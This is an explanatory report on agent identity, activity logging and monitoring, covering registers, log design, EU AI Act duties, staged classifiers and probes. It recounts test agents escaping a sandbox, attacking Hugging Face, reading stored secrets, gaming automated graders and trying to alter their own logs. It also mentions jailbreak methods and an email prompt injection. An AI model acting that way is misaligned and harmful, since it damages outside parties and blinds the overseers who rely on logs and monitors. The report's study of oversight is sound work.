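NIST's post recommends that companies use narrow, short-lived tokens now rather than wait, since existing standards support them. This advice suits a company that controls its own agents, but an airline has little control over the agents its customers bring. NIST says work on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to the consumer is in its early phases. It expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

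### Estonia's code and the American register

A draft proposal from Estonia's government would let people register an "agent code" in addition to their personal code, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A shared register would link the two codes so authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

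The first version would have let people and companies register several agents each. The government narrowed it to one agent per individual and left companies out for now. It plans to see how that works before going further. This makes the register simpler but the code less informative. If a traveller uses one agent for flights and another for banking, a single code cannot show which one placed an order, and withdrawing the code would presumably stop both. Leaving out companies also excludes many of the agents that do business with the public.

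Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the draft incomplete and contradictory, and possibly dangerous if adopted as written. Arne Ansper, its development manager, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents as reliably as a person with an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, giving broad authority to a weakly protected agent would create an easier way into services that the card protects. Ansper's objection is sound, because a thief could quote a registered agent's number. No ministry had approved the draft by the October deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery.

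In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. His office had released a discussion draft three weeks earlier (*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would keep a register of trusted agents, and NIST would identify technical standards for authenticating them. Agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. Independent groups would help the FTC check providers' work, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. The draft would also bar a provider from handing a user's authority to another agent without the user's specific consent, a rule that would cover the booking agency in the flight example.

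In the Lisbon booking, Estonia's register would link the agent to the traveller, and the American one would show whether the company providing the agent was registered. Neither would show the €300 limit, so the airline would still need a signed permission to learn about it.

Warner cited a recent attack in support of the bill. On the day the bill was introduced, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. A register of consumer agents would hardly have helped, because these agents got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, which left no opportunity for a site to check their ID.

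### Sites that would rather not deal with agents

An airline that earns money from adverts and seat upgrades has little reason to welcome an agent that picks the cheapest fare and ignores the rest. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, points out that such agents threaten some existing business models. If an agent identifies itself, the airline can block it, slow it down or favour an agent of its own more easily than if it looked like an ordinary customer.

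Warner's bill is largely about preventing large platforms from shutting out rival agents. Under the June draft, as summarised in FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, a large platform with its own agent would have to give rival agents an equivalent interface. It could charge fees only in line with cost, complexity and risk, and could block an agent only if the agent was unregistered or repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent. Smaller sites could still turn registered agents away. Because access is guaranteed only to registered agents, one that a programmer builds at home might be shut out along with the fraudulent ones.

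A site may not need to know whom an agent is acting for. Flanagan notes that an agent can prove it has authority to do something without revealing who granted that authority. An airline could ask for proof of permission to spend €300 when the agent searches for flights, and learn the traveller's name only when it issues the ticket. Withholding the name until then would make it harder for businesses to track one person's agents across sites.

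### Stolen credentials and agents without IDs

Anyone who copies an agent's credential can act in the agent's name. NIST warns that developers often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where other people or programs can find them. Defenses include short credential lifetimes and hardware keys. In some designs, an intermediary holds the credential and carries out the permitted operation, so the agent never has a credential to steal.

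None of these measures protects against a hijacked agent. If a malicious web page persuades the travel agent to buy a worthless €250 ticket, the agent signs the order with its real key, and the signature passes every check. Only the restrictions in the permission limit the loss. People can also lend their IDs, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for teenagers. Chan and colleagues warn that a forged or stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user who cannot show what went wrong, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

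Many agents will show no ID, because their makers never added one or their users want to stay hidden. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service for these people, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

A missing ID is stronger evidence of fraud when more honest agents have IDs. Suppose a shop can tell agents from people and receives orders from 20,000 honest agents and 100 fraudulent agents, none of which has an ID if it is fraudulent. If 10 percent of the honest agents have IDs, 18,100 agents are unidentified, and one in 181 of them is fraudulent. If 95 percent have IDs, only 1,100 are unidentified, and one in 11 is fraudulent. The shop then has good reason to look more closely at agents without an ID, but ten out of eleven of them have done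 nothing wrong, and the ID system doesn't show which ones are fraudulent.

If the shop cannot tell agents from people, as when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the fraudulent agents are also mixed in with the human customers. Even with 95 percent adoption, only one in 811 orders without an ID then comes from a fraudulent agent. The puzzles that websites use to keep out bots help somewhat, but AI systems have become increasingly good at solving them.

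Chan and colleagues therefore recommend experimenting with IDs on a limited scale. Services could require an ID for large payments or for contacting people, and elsewhere limit how many requests an agent without one can make. A fraudster using an agent to move a large sum would then have to obtain an ID, steal one or pass the agent off as a human. Obtaining an ID leaves a trail, and the owner of a stolen one may notice. The bank would have to spot something unusual in the payment itself to catch an agent posing as a human.

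## What an agent's log should record

An airline can use an identifier to find out whose agent bought a ticket. If the purchase goes wrong, the airline and the traveller also need to know what the agent did and who told it to. They can learn this only if somebody kept an activity log.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the traveller from the Lisbon example ends up with a ticket that the airline will not refund. The travel app's agent bought it through a booking agency's agent. The app's log might look like the one below. Every event would also include a task number, the exact model version, the identifier of the running agent and the name of the deployer, here the travel app. "P-51" is the traveller's signed permission, valid until 16:00, to buy one refundable economy ticket for up to €300.

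| Step | Time | Event and arguments | Result | Permission | Approval | Linked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Instruction from traveller: refundable economy seat to Lisbon on Friday, up to €300 | Task started | None needed | None needed | None |
| 2 | 14:02:15 | Tool call: search flights (Lisbon, Friday, economy, refundable) | Six offers, cheapest €280 | P-51, checked 14:02:14 | Automatic | None |
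| 3 | 14:02:58 | Tool call: request booking (cheapest offer, refundable, €280) | Seat held | P-51, checked 14:02:57 | Automatic | Booking agency's agent, task B-902 |
| 4 | 14:03:41 | Tool call: pay (€280 to booking agency) | Paid; ticket is non-refundable | P-51, checked 14:03:40 | Traveller, 14:03:36 | Booking agency's agent, task B-902 |

The traveller asked for a refundable seat, and the app's agent passed that condition on at step 3, so the mistake probably happened at the agency or the airline.

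Recording the time of each event puts events in order, and numbering the steps reveals missing events that would otherwise be easy to overlook. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that develops common formats for software records, points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

A log should name both the model version the agent requested and the one that answered, because providers update their models and resellers sometimes substitute them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, recommends that an agent's identifier point to a single running instance. If several agents share a login, or one agent serves several people and the log doesn't record which one it was acting for, investigators may identify the agent at fault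 but not the person responsible for it.

The log should record the user's instruction verbatim and store it separately from text that the agent read. If a web page contained an instruction to buy a different ticket, the log would then show that it came from the page. The arguments of a tool call are equally important, since "pay" alone doesn't show the amount or the recipient.

The log should record the result from the tool itself rather than the agent's account of it. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event together in 2025. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A record of who created the file, and from what source,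 would have distinguished it from a real export.

The permission field should include the time when the agent last checked its permission. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A log entry that contained only the word "authorised" would not show that the agent had relied on the old limit.

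An agent's log should record whether a person approved each action. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, already does this. Its log records whether the user approved the tool action, the user rejected it, or the agent started it automatically under existing permissions, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. An identifier links all the events that follow from one prompt.

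The last field links the task to other agents. Reid and colleagues propose execution-chain logging, in which an organisation records the whole sequence of events across all its agents, including the messages they send each other, their intermediate outputs and changes in their state. Even a complete record may not show who was at fault, because the decisive step can be hard to identify and sometimes the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable.

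### Content and metadata

A log can record both content and metadata. Content is what the agent read and wrote, such as the traveller's request, the tool's arguments and the ticket. Metadata is information about those events, such as the time, the name of the tool, the number of tokens and whether the call succeeded. From metadata alone, an investigator would learn that the travel agent called a payment tool at 14:03:41 and that the call succeeded. The investigator would need the content to learn the amount and the payee, or to see the word "non-refundable".

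OpenTelemetry's draft format for agents calls the record of a task a trace and each timed step within it a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every span to name the operation and the model provider. Each span should also include the agent's identifier and version if they are available, and token counts are recommended. Instructions, messages and outputs are recorded only if developers switch them on. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data.

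A log of metadata alone can leave out more than private messages. Cowork's log replaces the names of third-party plugins with a placeholder unless the customer also captures tool details. A company investigating a malicious plugin might therefore be unable to tell from its log which plugin the agent used. For Claude's add-ins to Word, Excel and other office programs, by contrast, Anthropic sends everything to the customer's log, including prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses.

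Along with the metadata, a company can store a fingerprint of the content, a short code computed from the text. The fingerprint reveals little about a long message, but if someone later produces the message, an investigator can use the fingerprint to check that it is the original.

OpenTelemetry's tables for creating and running an agent have no field for the deployer, the permission or the approval. A travel app could follow them exactly and still not record whether the traveller approved the payment. The app could add its own fields, as Anthropic has done for approvals in Cowork, but another company's software might not recognise them.

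The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry still marks them as in development and has moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to the software company TrueFoundry (2026). Companies are adopting the format anyway. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces for its API and its managed agents in October, and Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a trial version for Salesforce's own agents. Developers build agents with many software frameworks, and fitting each one to the conventions takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

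### Why nobody has the whole record

The travel app's log stops at the booking agency. To find out why the ticket was non-refundable, an investigator also needs the agency's record of task B-902 and the airline's record of the fare it sold. The payment company can confirm that €280 changed hands but not what the traveller wanted. The model provider has the model's input and output text, so it can see that the agent asked to make a payment, but it learns the outcome only from what the app's software sends back.

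Some new products divide the record further. In November 2026 Anthropic began a private trial that lets companies run its managed agents on their own premises or in their own cloud (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026), customers operate the servers, databases and programs that run the tools, and send model requests to Anthropic or other providers. If a customer splits one task between two providers, each will see only part of it. The customer gains control over its data, but a regulator that had planned to get everything from the model provider must also ask the customer.

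Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain. Each company can log its own agents, but nobody can join the logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz's shared reference number would help an investigator find the matching entries. Reid and colleagues would add a shared log that no participant can secretly alter and a common identity system that links each entry to a company whose identity others can verify. They would also have each company sign its own agents' records, but they point out that a signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the action took place.

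### Making changes visible

The booking agency in the Lisbon example has a motive to edit its log after the traveller complains. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. In the simplest design, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the agency changes "refundable" to "non-refundable" in an old entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

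The agency could still hide a change to the log by recalculating every later fingerprint, so it has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor or the travel app. An altered log will not match the fingerprint the outsider already has. The outsider doesn't need to see the log entries.

For large logs, software can combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint stands for the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of two billion, a company then has to show only about

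log₂(2 × 10⁹) ≈ 31 fingerprints,

or roughly a kilobyte of data. An airline could check the entry about its own booking without seeing anyone else's.

None of this guarantees that the company wrote an entry, or that the entry was true when the company wrote it. Comparing records from different companies is a better way to find omissions. If the payment company has a record of a payment from the travel app's agent and the app's log doesn't, the company that runs the app needs to explain the missing entry.

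### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and systems for uses the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control and policing.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

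Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs that deployers control. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

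In these articles, the provider is the company that puts the finished system on the market. If a software firm sells a recruitment agent built on Claude, the firm is the provider of that agent, and Anthropic's duties as a maker of general-purpose models come from other articles. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

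Each company has to keep only "the logs it controls" for six months, so the records stay divided between companies. The three articles don't require the companies to use a common task number. Most agents are also outside the high-risk class, including the travel agent and most agents that write code or pay invoices.

The duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

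Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft, EN 18229-1, covers which events to log, what deployers need to monitor a system, and what the instructions for use should say about logs. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the international standard reached its final draft and the European one went out for comment, but neither was finished by June. Once the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

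### What full logging costs

Srikumar, of the Partnership on AI, and Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) that logging everything costs too much. Their example is a bank whose agents sign up new clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, they say, storing and processing the data becomes impractically expensive.

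A rough calculation suggests that storage isn't the obstacle. Suppose a large provider's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, with 200 events per task and 5 kilobytes per event:

10,000,000 × 200 × 5 kB = 10 terabytes a day

Over six months that comes to about 1.8 petabytes, or 1.8 million gigabytes. If cloud storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, an assumed but ordinary price, the provider pays about $37,000 a month, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per task. Backup copies and faster storage could multiply the bill several times, but it would still not be large for such a company. At 10,000 tasks a day, the bank's log for six months would take up only 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk.

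The calculation assumes that the provider stores each piece of text once. But OpenTelemetry's optional input field holds the chat history sent to the model, which agents usually resend with every request. In the earlier example of 100 requests, a log that copied the history each time would contain 50.5 million tokens instead of 1 million. At about four bytes per token, that is 200 megabytes per task and 370 petabytes in six months, which would cost over $7 million a month to store. So full logging can be expensive, but mainly when the log stores the same text repeatedly.

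Srikumar and Nguyen have a stronger case about processing. Each task's log is about a megabyte, or roughly 250,000 tokens. If a model as large as the agent's read every log once, it would add about a quarter to the computation of a million-token task. Smaller models can do much of this reading with less computation, but someone still has to review what they flag.

The costs of securing and sharing logs are harder to estimate, and they would remain even if storage were free. A six-month archive of everything that agents read and wrote would be a valuable target for thieves and may contain passwords and API keys. Companies would also have to agree on what they can show each other without exposing customers or trade secrets.

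### Sampling, and what it misses

Companies that run computer networks faced a similar volume of data and stopped trying to record all of it. They use NetFlow, a system for monitoring network traffic, to record which machines communicated, when and how much, but not what they sent. On busy networks they may examine only one packet of data in a thousand. Srikumar and Nguyen offer this as a model for logging agents' activity.

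Sampling works well for activity that happens in bulk. If a fraud operation runs 100,000 tasks a day, a sample of one task in a thousand will contain about 100 of them, enough to reveal a pattern. It works badly for rare harm. Suppose that one task in a million does serious damage, which means ten of the provider's 10 million tasks a day. The chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them is

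1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

so the provider would wait about 100 days on average to record the first. And when a victim reports one of these tasks, there is a 99.9 percent chance that its log does not exist. A sampled network record has the same weakness, but a single packet seldom does much harm, whereas a single task by an agent can empty a bank account.

A provider that samples events instead of tasks will mostly get isolated steps that make little sense without the rest. If three companies handle one task and each independently keeps one task in a thousand, all three will keep the same task only once in a billion. To keep the same tasks, they would have to base the choice on a shared task number. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that matter most for deciding what to sample, including the operation, the provider and the model. These are available at the start of a step, before anyone can tell whether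 it will go wrong.

Srikumar and Nguyen would therefore also vary the level of detail by risk, logging much more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. Under the same assumptions as before, a provider could keep metadata for every task at, say, 500 bytes per event, and full content for only the 1 percent of tasks with the highest stakes. Six months of these logs would take up about 200 terabytes, a ninth of the space needed for full logs. But more and more tasks may belong in the high-risk group. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of tools that let agents act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

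It is also hard to tell in advance which agents are low-risk. One of Srikumar and Nguyen's examples is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by sending an email. A company that ranked agents by their job might well have put the assistant in the group with the least detailed logs. The metadata could have shown that the assistant read an email and then opened some files, but not the attacker's instructions, which were in the text of the email.

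## Finding harmful activity and acting on it in time

An investigator can use a log after someone complains, but to stop an agent while it is still working, the provider has to notice the harm without a complaint. No company could employ enough people to read millions of tasks a day, so providers screen traffic in stages, with software doing most of the reading and people making the hardest decisions.

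### From an automatic check to a human decision

Suppose a fraudster has an agent look up small companies and email them invoices for work that nobody did. The model provider runs an automatic check that takes little compute on all its traffic, usually with a classifier, a program that scores how likely text is to be harmful. If the score passes a set level, a second check uses more compute, often with a language model that reads more of the task and can compare the invoices with the instructions behind them. If the task still looks suspicious, it goes to a human reviewer.

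The reviewer can pause the agent, ban the account, warn the companies that received invoices, or report the case to the authorities. A pause is easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than a ban. Warning the companies may be the most useful step once the emails have gone out.

Screening in stages is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for finding objects in pictures, which used a quick test to discard the great majority of images and ran more intensive computation only on the doubtful ones. The drawback, as *Exstill* (2026) points out, is that the stronger check runs only on what the quick one flags. If the quick check doesn't flag the fraudster's instructions, they get no further review.

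The provider also has to choose whether the agent waits for the result of each check. Waiting prevents harm but slows down every task. If each tool call needs a one-second check, a task with 200 calls takes more than three minutes longer. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its more thorough safety model in parallel so that it doesn't delay the answer. That is reasonable for a draft that the user has yet to read, but for a payment, a result that arrives a minute late may be useless. It therefore makes sense to delay irreversible actions until they have been checked, and to check the rest afterwards.

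### What screening costs

Anthropic's system for guarding Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how far the compute cost of monitoring can fall. Anthropic trained the original classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of what Claude may and may not help with. One classifier read the user's input and another Claude's output. The system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it increased compute costs by 23.7 percent, and Claude refused an additional 0.38 percent of harmless requests. The compute increase was estimated from the number of tokens the classifiers would process for 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*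 (2025).

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the system harder to beat while using less compute. Testers had got past the original by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces, or by having Claude answer in code words. A classifier that reads only the output may miss that the food flavourings in an answer stand for chemicals. Anthropic therefore used one classifier to read the request and answer together. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it took 50 percent more compute than the original pair of classifiers.

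They then put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size, which sent about 10 percent of the traffic on to the larger one. This cut compute to 28 percent of what the old system used. The largest reduction came from replacing the small classifier with a probe. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as much.

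The finished system costs 3.5 percent as much as the old one. If the old system added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude, the new one adds

23.7% × 0.035 ≈ 0.8%,

which fits Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on real traffic to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05 percent for refusal.

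Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on this version. They found one serious weakness but no single technique that worked on all eight test questions. An intermediate version without the probe had also survived Anthropic's bounty programme, but experts outside the programme broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort. The result is good evidence that an attack takes work, but weaker evidence that a determined group would fail.

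The 1 percent figure covers screening for one kind of harm, whose subject is fairly recognisable. Other harms can be harder to recognise, since false invoices, for example, contain the same words as real ones. Monitoring agents more broadly also seems to take more compute. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use by customers of GPT-6 Astra for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its users' interests, and says this takes significant compute. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so a bank or travel app that uses the model through an API cannot run one itself.

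### Ten million tasks, a hundred of them harmful

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a provider's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful. An automatic check catches 95 percent of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Over 99 percent of flagged tasks are harmless, so the provider cannot safely ban every flagged account. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each task, the provider needs about 420 reviewers working eight hours a day to find the 95 harmful ones.

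A second check that uses more resources per task can reduce the number of flagged tasks. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the harmful tasks it receives and 1 percent of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the cheap check | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
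| Flagged by both checks | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

Eight reviewers could handle the remaining cases, nearly half of which would be harmful. The provider has missed about 14 harmful tasks, five because the first check didn't flag them and nine or ten because the second check cleared them.

Real checks tend to make the same mistakes because they often learn from the same examples, use related models and read the same words. If one check wrongly flags a security course, another is likely to do the same. If the second check wrongly flagged 20 percent of the first check's false alarms instead of 1 percent, reviewers would get 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted jailbreaks and found that two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other more than a classifier and a probe did. Pairing a classifier with a probe also stopped more attacks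 than pairing two classifiers, so a provider gains more from adding a check that works differently than from adding another of the same kind.

The provider could make the low-compute first check more sensitive to miss fewer harmful tasks. Suppose it caught 99 percent of them but also flagged 5.5 percent of everything else, about the share that Anthropic's probe passes on. With the same second check, the provider would catch 89 harmful tasks instead of 86, and reviewers would get 5,500 false alarms. Flagging this many tasks works only if the second check is very precise. Anthropic's second check is that precise, since the whole system marks only one query in 2,000 for refusal. At 10 million queries a day, that still means 5,000 refusals.

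Agents also make many requests per task, which multiplies the errors. If a check wrongly flags 0.05 percent of requests, at random, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 100 requests is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

One harmless task in twenty would then stop because of a false alarm. False alarms probably cluster in a few subjects, such as biology, so most users would see far fewer and some biologists far more. Scoring the task as a whole avoids much of this problem, but it requires processing more of the task before deciding whether to stop it.

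Harmful activity is even harder to detect when someone splits it across several accounts or providers, because each check covers only one part, which may look harmless on its own.

The assumed rate of one harmful task in 100,000 may be too high. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be closed, and found four incidents, or about one in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At the error rates in the example, the two checks together would have wrongly flagged about 4,800 transcripts. A company looking for past mistakes can review that many in a few weeks, but it can't do so while an agent waits for permission to continue.

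### Stopping a tool call before it runs

Because an agent acts through its tools, the last good chance to stop it is just before a tool call runs. In its own tests, Anthropic uses a classifier to detect when a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The software acts first and a person reviews the decision afterwards, which reverses the usual order. This suits a test, where ending a harmless task by mistake matters very little.

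OpenAI offers a milder version to customers of its coding agent, Codex. In "auto-review" mode, a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user. Asking the user helps when the agent has misunderstood an instruction, but not when the user is committing the fraud.

### Reading the reasoning trace

A tool call shows what an agent is about to do, and the agent's reasoning trace may show why. A call to open a company's payroll file looks the same whether the agent is correcting an error or preparing to copy the data. A monitor, usually another language model, can sometimes distinguish the two by reading the trace.

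Traces are reliable only while models have no incentive to leave things out of them. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. Someone who read only the traces would then think the model had improved. Training a model to write cleaner traces can therefore damage the evidence that monitors depend on.

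Newer models may also depend less on written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's published tests, reports that monitoring reasoning traces works substantially less well for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more without writing any reasoning down, and it has more control over what it writes. The commentary quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing", although it remains OpenAI's main bet.

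Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) also includes a plan for the loss of readable traces. The laboratory expects to rely next on AI control, which means methods that limit what a model can do even if it is working against its developer. These include watching its actions, restricting its access and checking its work. Tool calls would then matter more, because an agent has to act even if it hides its reasons.

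### The attack on Hugging Face as a test of monitoring

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI has published a technical report with enough dates and times to follow what the company's monitoring caught and how its staff responded. The agents were running in OpenAI's own research environment, without the safeguards that customers' agents have, so the case is evidence about a company's internal monitoring rather than its checks on ordinary customers.

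There were signs in May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using a shared internal service both as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

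The software worked on that occasion, and the error came in human review. The error was understandable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that would look alarming anywhere else, so the test is usually the right explanation for an alarm. The responders correctly traced the alert to the test, but they judged the danger by what the agents had been told to do, even though the alert showed the agents doing something else.

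Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but the hacking tests resumed on 7 July with the same agents. On 8 July agents reached the internet again. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

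The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A reviewer who looked at alerts once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of any of this at the time. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

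On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. On 20 July the responders to this alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the attack on its systems. From that match and other shared evidence, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, and it notified Hugging Face the same day.

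Stopping the model took longer than finding it. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the research model's family, but then found another copy, which it shut down on 29 July. If a company needs ten days to find all the copies of a model on its own machines, a regulator should not assume that an order to stop takes effect at once. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt all tests of a given type of agent or task across the company.

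### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI has since installed monitoring that reads agents' reasoning and actions. The company says this would have caught the early activity and paged its security staff "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". That is plausible, because the agents used the message board for days before the attack and their traces were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automated graders.

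But this test was retrospective. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the incident, so it knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and the result does not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar incident. The claim also concerns only the catch rate, and the base-rate example shows that false alarms matter as much. A monitor that paged staff about every odd step in a hacking test would have paged them before the breach, but it would also have raised many false alarms. A more convincing test would use new incidents, or staged ones that the monitor's builders had not seen, and would count false alarms as well as catches. OpenAI plans automated drills of roughly this sort for its security controls.

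An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody did. OpenAI has therefore made pausing the default. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these targets, the tests that triggered the 19 July alert should have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

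The new default might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders did not doubt that the activity was real but thought it was acceptable. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that responders must escalate whatever they think of them, such as unauthorised communication between agents. This list addresses the June mistake more directly than a time limit does.

The agents also tried to tamper with evidence. At OpenAI's request, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. Forlini reports that the groups concluded the agents could already produce answers to the test without solving it properly, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. As part of that effort, the agents undertook a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed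 changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that there was little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Even so, a company should keep the records its monitor reads somewhere the agent cannot write to. The stolen credentials for the security tool show that the monitor needs the same protection.

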